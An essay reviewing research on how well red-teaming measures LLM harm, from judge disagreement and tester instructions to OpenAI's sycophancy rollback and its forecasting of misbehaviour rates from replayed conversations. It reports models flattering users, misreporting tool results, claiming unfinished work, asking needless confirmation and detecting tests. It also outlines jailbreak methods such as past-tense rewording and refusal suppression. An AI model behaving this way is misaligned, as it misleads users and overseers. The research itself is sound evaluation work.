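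People usually assemble test collections more haphazardly. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Those who reused a collection generally kept its categories of harm. One interviewee chose mostly requests about illegal activity because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular benchmark, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them.

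Several also complained that the collections are repetitive. One said that a collection of more than 100 supposedly different harmful actions mostly reworded the same ones. Repetition can distort a score. If 30 of 100 requests ask for the same bomb recipe in different words, a single fix could lower the attack success rate by 30 percentage points without correcting any other weakness.

### How the judge changes the score

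A judge can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds, t the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. On average, the reported success rate will be t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can receive different scores. Two chatbots might each give a harmful response to half of all attacks, and a judge might be right 80% of the time about both. With the first chatbot, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

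The same formula implies that false alarms matter more as systems get safer. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the reported rate will be about 6%, and most of the recorded successes will be errors. If the developer then halved the true rate, the reported rate would only fall to about 5.5%.

Judges make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges assessed the same jailbreak method on two of Anthropic's models. The rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

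Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, examined this problem more systematically. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests, then gave the same set of responses to each of eight automated judges taken from published research. The judges ranged from a simple search for refusal phrases to GPT-4o with detailed instructions. Wan also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks, GCG, by hand.

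GCG succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3 by Wan's labels, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but nearly all of these were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that Wan had labelled as successes, and the score depends on how those cases are judged.

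Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was weaker. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, partly because it didn't count many of Llama 3's replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The first gap could be due to chance once Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons they made. But a paper that used only one of the judges might well have named the wrong model as safer.

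The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the overall rate was 4.6% when a rating of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Large differences between attacks held up much better across judges. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the model itself to suppress refusals, and all eight judges rated it far more successful than GCG, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points. The study covers only two old models, and its human labels come from one person, so it can't establish which judge is best. But it does show how much a score can depend on the choice of judge when successful attacks are rare.

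### Disagreements about what counts as harmful

Some disputes about whether an attack succeeded would remain even with a more accurate judge, because judges can use different criteria. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked to write fake news produces an obvious joke about a Tesla powered by pizza and adds that the story is false. A judge that looks only for refusals will count this as a successful attack because the model did what the user asked, while a person may count it as a failure because they see nothing in it that could hurt anyone.

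Red-teaming researchers often do not specify what they mean by harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever judge they used to decide what was harmful.

The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty. Some described models that refuse a request and then answer it in the same reply. One pointed out that a model asked for a bomb recipe may give instructions that would never work. Two were unsure whether quoting the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song should count as a copyright violation. Another, working abroad, found it hard to assess prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from that of his home country.

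They also explained why they rely on automated judges despite these doubts. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another used three automated judges, hoping they would make up for one another's weaknesses, but found that a language-model judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Most still trusted human judgment more. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on their red-teaming projects, although one noted that only a specialist can tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so large AI companies may handle these problems better.

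Disputes over what counts as harm affect much of the field. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues separated harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from harms that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with widely recognised ones.

### How the instructions change the score

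The survey also suggested that red-teamers' instructions could affect what they found. Narrow instructions might make them overlook other risks, while vague ones might lead them away from risks that matter in practice. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. For example, some simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with detailed definitions.

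The experiment used the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set nine times, to target each of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The kinds of harm were physical, psychological, and harm to autonomy, which includes the theft of intellectual property. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

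The attacker was also a model. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and refined them with a standard automated method. Feffer and colleagues ran the attacks against five target models, making 22,500 attempts, and obtained 20,812 usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged all of them. Because the attacker, method and judge stayed the same, any systematic difference in results on the same target should come from the instructions.

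| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The averages for each level of detail hide larger, conflicting effects. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a comparatively well-guarded model, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and 5.3% when they asked for ricin, probably because naming a notorious poison triggered refusals. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best across the five targets, succeeding 22.7% of the time.

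If the difference between instructions with and without examples is real, a company could lower its attack success rate by about a third, from 21.7% to 14.4%, just by removing the examples from its red team's instructions. It might easily credit the drop to its latest safety training.

The evidence for that effect is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in many other ways that could explain the results. When the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker, the effects of length and detail remained. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant unless the researchers left the differences between the five sets out of their analysis.

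Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected the odds of a successful attack (the ratio of successes to failures), using five targets with similar defences. Switching the instructions to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and switching to a different target changed them by a factor of 1.31. They concluded that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under attack. When they added a much better defended commercial model, however, the factor for switching targets rose to about 5.7. Differences in instructions could therefore distort a comparison between two similarly defended models, but they are unlikely to hide the difference between a weakly defended model and a well defended one.

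Human testers might react differently from the models in this experiment, because they can ask the organisers for clarification, get bored or ignore the examples. Until someone runs the experiment with people, the safest lesson is that organisers should disclose the instructions they gave testers. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without those instructions, and that testers who can't publish the full text for security reasons should at least describe its main features. They add that a clean result can't rule out harms that testers weren't asked to look for.

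### Why a reproduced failure is useful without a rate

Defenders of red-teaming reply that a team can improve a system without measuring anything. OpenAI built a safeguard after testers showed that GPT-4o could imitate its users' voices. It didn't need to know whether this happened in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million.

The critics largely accept that red-teaming can uncover harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their argument exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to produce examples of bad behaviour and uncover problems nobody had thought of. Feffer and colleagues found that, in all six of the case studies from 2024, red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They describe the evaluations carried out so far as necessary but perhaps insufficient. Critics also still use attack success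 rates. The 2026 experiment on instructions uses them throughout as a rough guide to where results differ.

Companies also use red-teaming to make decisions that depend on a measurement, even if nobody writes it down as a percentage, and an example of a failure doesn't provide one. A product team with 30 reproduced failures and time to fix ten needs some idea of how often each occurs or how much damage it could do. Engineers who have repaired a fault need to know whether they have fixed the general weakness or only the examples they were given. A manager deciding whether to release the system needs to know how much risk remains.

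Reproducing a response doesn't prove that it is harmful. A tester could get the pizza-powered Tesla story a hundred times, and colleagues could still disagree about whether it was a failure. Judging a single example therefore depends on the success criteria as much as calculating a success rate does.

Most of the critics' remedies take little work. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define the threat model before they start, check that complying with each request would actually break the rules, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and method of attack. Wan and colleagues suggest checking the judge against a small sample labelled by people and, when comparing models, checking whether the result holds under more than one judge.

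Some of the evidence for repeated testing and fixing stands up well to these criticisms. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of the same set of attacks so sharply that only an extremely inconsistent judge could have produced the gap by mistake. Microsoft's comparison of its Phi-3 models with their rivals is more vulnerable to the criticisms because the scores were so close that a different judge or cutoff might change the order.

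Red-teaming scores are least reliable when customers use them to compare two companies. The companies have probably used different requests, numbers of tries, judges and instructions, and any one of these could account for a difference of a few percentage points.

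## The case that many harms appear only when people use the system

Some critics, many of them social scientists, argue that an attack success rate can't show how much harm a system will do, because that also depends on who uses it, for how long and in what setting. They call harms that depend on these factors sociotechnical, meaning that the technology and its social surroundings produce them together. In their view, the rate would miss these factors even if red-teamers agreed on what counts as harm, found a perfect judge and recorded every attempt, so that it accurately described how the system responds to attacks.

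An AI tool that ranks job applicants might have a slight bias against older people. A manager at one firm might read every application and treat the ranking as a rough hint, while a manager at another rejects everyone outside the top ten without reading their applications. The tool and its red-teaming results are the same at both firms, but the bias does far more damage at the second.

### What observers saw at a hacking conference

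In August 2023, more than 2,200 people took part in a public red-teaming event at DEFCON, an annual computer security conference. They attacked eight language models from developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 50-minute slots. Researchers from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance observed the event. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) used it to make an early version of the sociotechnical argument.

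The organisers set 21 challenges and grouped them under the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Participants submitted more than 2,000 attempts, and over 1,000 succeeded. It is easy to tell whether a model has revealed the number. Another challenge was to make a model assert that some group of people is less valuable than others. A pass on this challenge is much less informative, because a model that never says such a thing may still rank that group's job applications lower.

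Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works well when everyone agrees on what counts as a flaw and somebody has committed the resources to fix it, but works badly for contested ideas such as fairness, or as a seal of approval. They want developers to combine it with outside audits, public consultation and assessments of a system's likely impact.

They also note that the fixed challenges left no room to discover problems nobody had anticipated, and some participants doubted that the event counted as red-teaming at all. The fixed format was a limit of this event, however. Microsoft's red team, for example, has much more freedom to look for new kinds of harm.

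### Who decides what counts as harm

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues at Microsoft Research examine the people who do the testing. They observe that AI companies readily admit their systems will produce some harmful content, but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful or whether their own teams are the right people to judge.

They see a parallel with the early years of social media, when platforms had their own engineers decide which posts to remove. One rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". The engineers were much less diverse than the platforms' users and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies could repeat the mistake. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release in 2023, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the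 field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

The parallel serves only as a warning, because the essay presents no new empirical research. Companies can also recruit more widely, as OpenAI did when it consulted mental health experts about GPT-5. But even with more varied testers, someone still has to decide what to do when they disagree, for example about whether a chatbot should explain contraception to a 14-year-old.

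Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that AI red-teamers have also narrowed the method. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and found that testers mainly look for flaws by sending prompts. Red teams in the armed forces and computer security look beyond the technology, because failures often arise from a combination of people, routines and equipment. Researchers who study disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident likewise examine ordinary working practices as well as faulty parts.

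A red team that took this wider view of a hospital chatbot would ask questions that prompting the chatbot can't answer, such as who reads its advice at night, how staff learn about updates, and what happens when a nurse disagrees with it.

Singh and colleagues also object that organisers invite the public to test only systems that companies have already built. Participants can report that a companion chatbot for children says something cruel, but nobody asks them whether the company should make one.

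### Harms that testers overlook and harms that they cannot see

These critics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that red teams miss harms they could have found. A team may miss a harm by chance, since 500 test conversations will probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000. It may also not think to look, as when it writes only hostile messages and misses a fault that affects friendly users. More or better tests would help in both cases.

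The more radical claim is that even a tester with unlimited time and imagination would miss some harms, because those harms don't show up in the system's responses. Testers could have found most of the best-documented failures in released products, though critics often cite such failures as evidence for this claim.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, and besides flattering people it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the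 episode.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks. The update scored well on standard tests of personality, general usefulness, and skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, along with questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when the company compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version.

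Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Yet sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for in hands-on testing, and no test required for launch measured it. Managers had to weigh a few testers' unease against good test scores and happy users. They launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

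The user trial suggests that contact with real people is not always enough to expose such problems. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. In the trial, favourable ratings of the same kind then counted towards launching the update, so the trial was likely to reward the fault it should have caught.

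The episode shows that checks aimed mainly at malicious users can miss a danger to people who mean no harm. It isn't a straightforward failure of red-teaming, though. OpenAI says it red-teams its most advanced models and those that add risky new features, but it doesn't mention red-teaming this update.

Testers could have found the sycophancy before launch by sending the old and new versions a hundred bad plans, such as quitting a job to bet on horses, and counting how often each version praised the plans. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to hold back a model if testers have a bad impression of it, even when its test results are good.

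It was harder to know that such a test was needed. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Nobody could have learned that by studying the model. Information about use therefore matters even for harms that are easy to test for, because it helps testers decide what to test.

### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

A few months later, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI published the statement after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It didn't say how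 often the safeguards had failed.

A long conversation is riskier than a short one, even if the model's safeguards don't weaken along the way, because it contains more replies. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with five replies has about a 0.5% chance of including an unsafe one, and a conversation with 200 replies has about an 18% chance. If the safeguards also weaken, the chance is higher. The automated adversary that Microsoft used on Phi-3 stopped after five or eight turns, so it would have revealed little about either effect.

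OpenAI reported progress that autumn, putting GPT-5's reliability in longer and more difficult conversations at over 95% after an update, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

In May 2026 the company announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It had trained ChatGPT to connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation, and had introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. For example, a question about the height of a bridge may look harmless in a new chat, but it is worrying if the user wrote about suicide the night before.

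OpenAI tested the changes on simulated conversations with people at high risk. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% where the user might harm others. When the warning signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses from the model that was then ChatGPT's default improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

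These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The May tests were evidently harder than those behind the earlier figure, because a model that already responds safely 95% of the time can't improve by half. All the results come from simulated conversations. OpenAI didn't publish a harm rate for long conversations with real users, so outsiders can't tell how much safer those have become.

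Still, red-teaming can detect this weakness. Once testers know that the length of a conversation matters, they can hold longer ones, and OpenAI's own work shows that a developer can build such tests and measure a change.

### The evaluation gap and its medical example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. Part of the gap comes from poor tests, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by using shortcuts. The gap also arises because people use AI in more ways than any set of tests can cover. Researchers have got around safety training just by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

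The report cites two studies to illustrate the gap between benchmark scores and real-world behaviour. In one, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores barely changed. The report infers that some harms surface only once a system is in use, but the researchers found these errors by experiment, without releasing the models to the public. Their study is better evidence that standard benchmarks can miss faults that a well-chosen test will find.

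The other example is medical. According to the report, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The report cites *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), but that paper's abstract describes something quite different.

The study concerns Polaris, an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-up calls and administrative work but doesn't diagnose anyone. The researchers based their approach partly on red-teaming, and more than 6,000 US nurses and doctors evaluated over 307,000 calls with successive versions of the agent. Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, says it hired these clinicians to make "test calls", which it counts separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*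 (2026), a later paper on the company's work, also places the evaluation before real-world deployment.

The results also support the opposite conclusion. Correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. Errors that might cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Errors that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%.

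Bhimani and colleagues present the study as a success for repeated testing and fixing, not as evidence of a gap between tests and use. It can't rule out such a gap either, because nurses and doctors, unlike many patients, know which symptoms to mention and can recognise bad advice. Comparing the 99.38% with the accuracy of advice in the calls with patients would have been the way to check, but the abstract gives no error rates for those calls.

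This makes two of the report's own examples weak support for the idea that some harms can appear only in use. It doesn't disprove the evaluation gap, and both of OpenAI's disclosures concern failures that reached real users.

### NIST's comparison of red-teaming with everyday use

Testing the same system through both red-teaming and everyday use is a more direct way to look for a gap between their results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in a pilot study. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

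NIST tested applications on harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. One task was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, a substitute for keeping private or dangerous information secret. The others were to plan meals around a person's dietary needs and to give accurate travel advice. NIST ran a fixed list of prompts, asked red-teamers to make the applications break their rules, and asked field testers simply to use them for the tasks. When it planned the programme, NIST said that field testing can reveal what content people actually come across and whether, how often and for whom it has an effect.

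Expert reviewers then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) includes scores for three of the applications as examples.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
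| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The three methods gave different results. The fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer, and the meal planner much riskier, than red-teaming or field testing did. Red-teaming produced a higher risk score than field testing for the travel and meal planners, but a lower one for the television guide.

Some of this disagreement disappears when only the expert reviewers' assessments count. Red-teaming scores were then slightly higher than field-testing scores for all three applications, by 0.17 to 0.46 points. The television guide's poor field score came from its users, who gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, so the problem found in field testing was different from the one the red-teamers were trying to cause.

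The pilot can't establish whether red-teaming predicts harm. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task, so nobody can check whether red-teaming ranked them correctly. The samples were also small, and the meal planner's score of 6.30 is based on a list of eight prompts.

Field testers also differ from ordinary customers. NIST gave them a task and afterwards asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. It did not ask whether anyone had eaten the meal and become ill. Even on such simple subjects, the experts sometimes could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. Before NIST calibrated their assessments, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741.

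### Bringing users and settings into the test

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that tests should be more like real use. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, propose testing whole systems, meaning products together with their users and surroundings. For example, a developer that finds nothing wrong with a language model might still need to know what happens when a student uses an educational app based on it.

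The plan would start with written safety rules for each product. Red-teamers would then try the methods a motivated attacker might realistically use, usually over many turns. With a voice assistant, they would also vary accents, sarcasm and background noise. With an agent that can browse the web or make payments, they would hide attacks in the material it reads. They would simulate the people and other AI systems around the product. After release, the developer would monitor whole histories of use instead of single requests, and the red team would try to slip past that monitoring.

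Scale's researchers agree with the sociotechnical critics that context matters, but disagree with them about values. They think red-teamers focus too much on abstract social biases and too little on concrete harms such as fraud and leaked data. Specific rules for a product are easier to test than a general commitment to fairness. But the company that sells the product will usually write those rules, so Gillespie and colleagues' question about whose values count still applies. A chatbot that screens tenants could follow every rule its owner wrote and still treat applicants unfairly.

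Testers have started to involve domain experts and more realistic users. Microsoft's red team has played people in distress, and Transluce built its simulated crises with clinicians. In a randomised trial, University of Oxford researchers gave nearly 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. According to the university's summary, chatbots can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise an emergency. A trial like this tests the person and the chatbot together, which no set of prompts can do. But the participants' symptoms were invented, and they might behave differently if they were frightened and in pain.

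Simulated users are cheaper than volunteers, but it is hard to know how closely they resemble real people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) warns that its simulated patient, a language model, may not answer as real patients would. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, used invented scenarios so that others could repeat the tests and no patient would be at risk. The researchers acknowledge that these scenarios missed much of the complexity of real care, including how it unfolds over time.

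### Harms that do not appear in any transcript

More realistic tests can catch sycophancy and weakening safeguards, because both show up in what the model writes. Other harms can't be detected from the model's output alone. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for a year. It is kind and truthful, and now and then it suggests that he call his sister, but he gradually stops seeing other people. A tester could read every message and find nothing wrong, because whether the chatbot harmed him depends on what he would have done without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow many people like him and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

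A hospital might introduce an AI assistant that is right 99% of the time and have its nurses check every answer. After six months without a serious mistake, the nurses might stop checking, and the 1% of answers that are wrong would begin to reach patients. A red team that tested the assistant before and after this change would get the same results, because only the nurses' behavior would have changed.

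*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws on the experience of drug regulators to argue that AI developers need both testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Before a drug goes on sale, it is almost impossible to anticipate some of its side effects, or what will happen when doctors prescribe it for unapproved purposes or to kinds of patient rarely included in the trials.

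Catching the equivalent harms from AI requires monitoring what happens outside the chat. Replaying real conversations through a new model, as OpenAI's researchers propose, would reproduce how people write to a chatbot, but those conversations don't show what happened after they ended. Finding that out requires complaints, incident reports or studies that follow the users.

Incident reports can also improve later tests. A US database of medical device incidents revealed failures linked to patients' race, and health officials used these findings when they wrote new guidelines on who should be represented in trials before a device reaches the market.

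## The case for forecasting harm from real conversations

A company that runs a popular chatbot has a record of what people ask it, how they phrase their requests and how long they keep talking. Testers who write their own prompts have to guess at this. Researchers at OpenAI propose that, before releasing a new model, the developer give it old conversations to continue, count how often it misbehaves, and treat the count as a forecast to check after release.

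According to Williams and colleagues, the usual tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, their prompts are much harder or stranger than ordinary messages, and models often detect that they are being tested. Replaying a representative sample of real conversations is meant to reduce all three problems. To look for rarer failures, a developer can replay more conversations instead of paying people to write more prompts.

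Supporters of this approach want to keep red-teaming. In its summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI calls the method a complement to red-teaming, which the company still considers necessary for failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a tenant has been asking ChatGPT about a broken boiler and, in her fourth message, asks whether she can legally withhold rent. To test an unreleased model, the researchers keep the conversation up to and including that message, discard everything after it, and have the new model answer instead. If the new model claims to have looked up the law when it hasn't, they count that as a failure.

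OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and it has five steps. First, the researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Second, the new model writes the next reply in each conversation, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. Third, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. Fourth, the researchers add any important discoveries to the list, finalise the instructions that an AI judge will use to recognise each kind of misbehaviour, and record how often the judge finds each one. These rates are the forecasts, which managers can use when deciding whether to release the model. Fifth, after the release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

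The fifth step makes this a test of predictive validity, which neither Microsoft's work on Phi-3 nor Anthropic's on its classifiers included.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

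The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. The team then compared the forecasts with conversations from the second and third weeks after the release. It also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

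### Whether a failure will become more or less common

A manager deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. That test had scores for nine kinds of harmful content, so the three changes of model gave 27 cases to predict. The rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

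The simulation correctly predicted, for example, that hateful replies would become more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation predicted the wrong direction only for sexual content under GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The Challenging Prompts also gave the wrong direction in this case.

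The simulation and the Challenging Prompts disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, three about extremism and two about help with violent crime, and the simulation was right in all five. But no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts about extremism, so that score stayed at zero and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. In the ten cases that weren't about extremism, the simulation was right in nine and the Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation may also have been lucky with extremism, because it based those predictions on only a few flagged replies. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in nine and the simulation in eight.

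The ties reveal a weakness of fixed tests, however. Once every model passes, the score can't show that a newer model is worse. GPT-5.4 passed all the extremism prompts, yet it produced extremist content in real use more than five times as often as GPT-5.2.

The Challenging Prompts are only a partial stand-in for red-teaming, so seven out of 13 isn't a score for red-teaming itself. Like red-teaming, they concentrate on hard cases, because they are real messages that earlier models handled badly. But the prompts are fixed, whereas a red-teamer who meets a refusal tries something else. They are also poorly suited to finding a weakness that first appears in a new model, because they come from the failures of older ones.

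These prompts also test less than a full red-team exercise can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, says that the company runs them on the model without the product's other safeguards and that the error rates don't represent average use. Williams and colleagues were therefore using the prompts for something they weren't designed for.

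The study doesn't compare red-teaming results with harm rates in real use, but it gives some reason to doubt that attack success rates track those harm rates closely. Hard cases taken from real use should track them at least as well as attacks that testers invent, and the hard cases in this study tracked them only loosely.

### How often each failure will occur

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues express errors as multiples, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the median error across all their forecasts was a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

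The forecast and observed rates were also strongly correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect fit. But some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists, and anyone with the previous model's figures would know that. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

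Overall, the simulation did no better than this. For GPT-5.4 it came closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method had an advantage, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The published rates imply a median error of about 1.5 for both methods.

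The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
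| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that GPT-5.4 would invent facts less than half as often, but the rate rose. The scoring method gives more weight to common behaviours, so this success and this failure nearly cancelled out. The simulation's error about the model using the browser as a calculator was then the main reason it scored worse.

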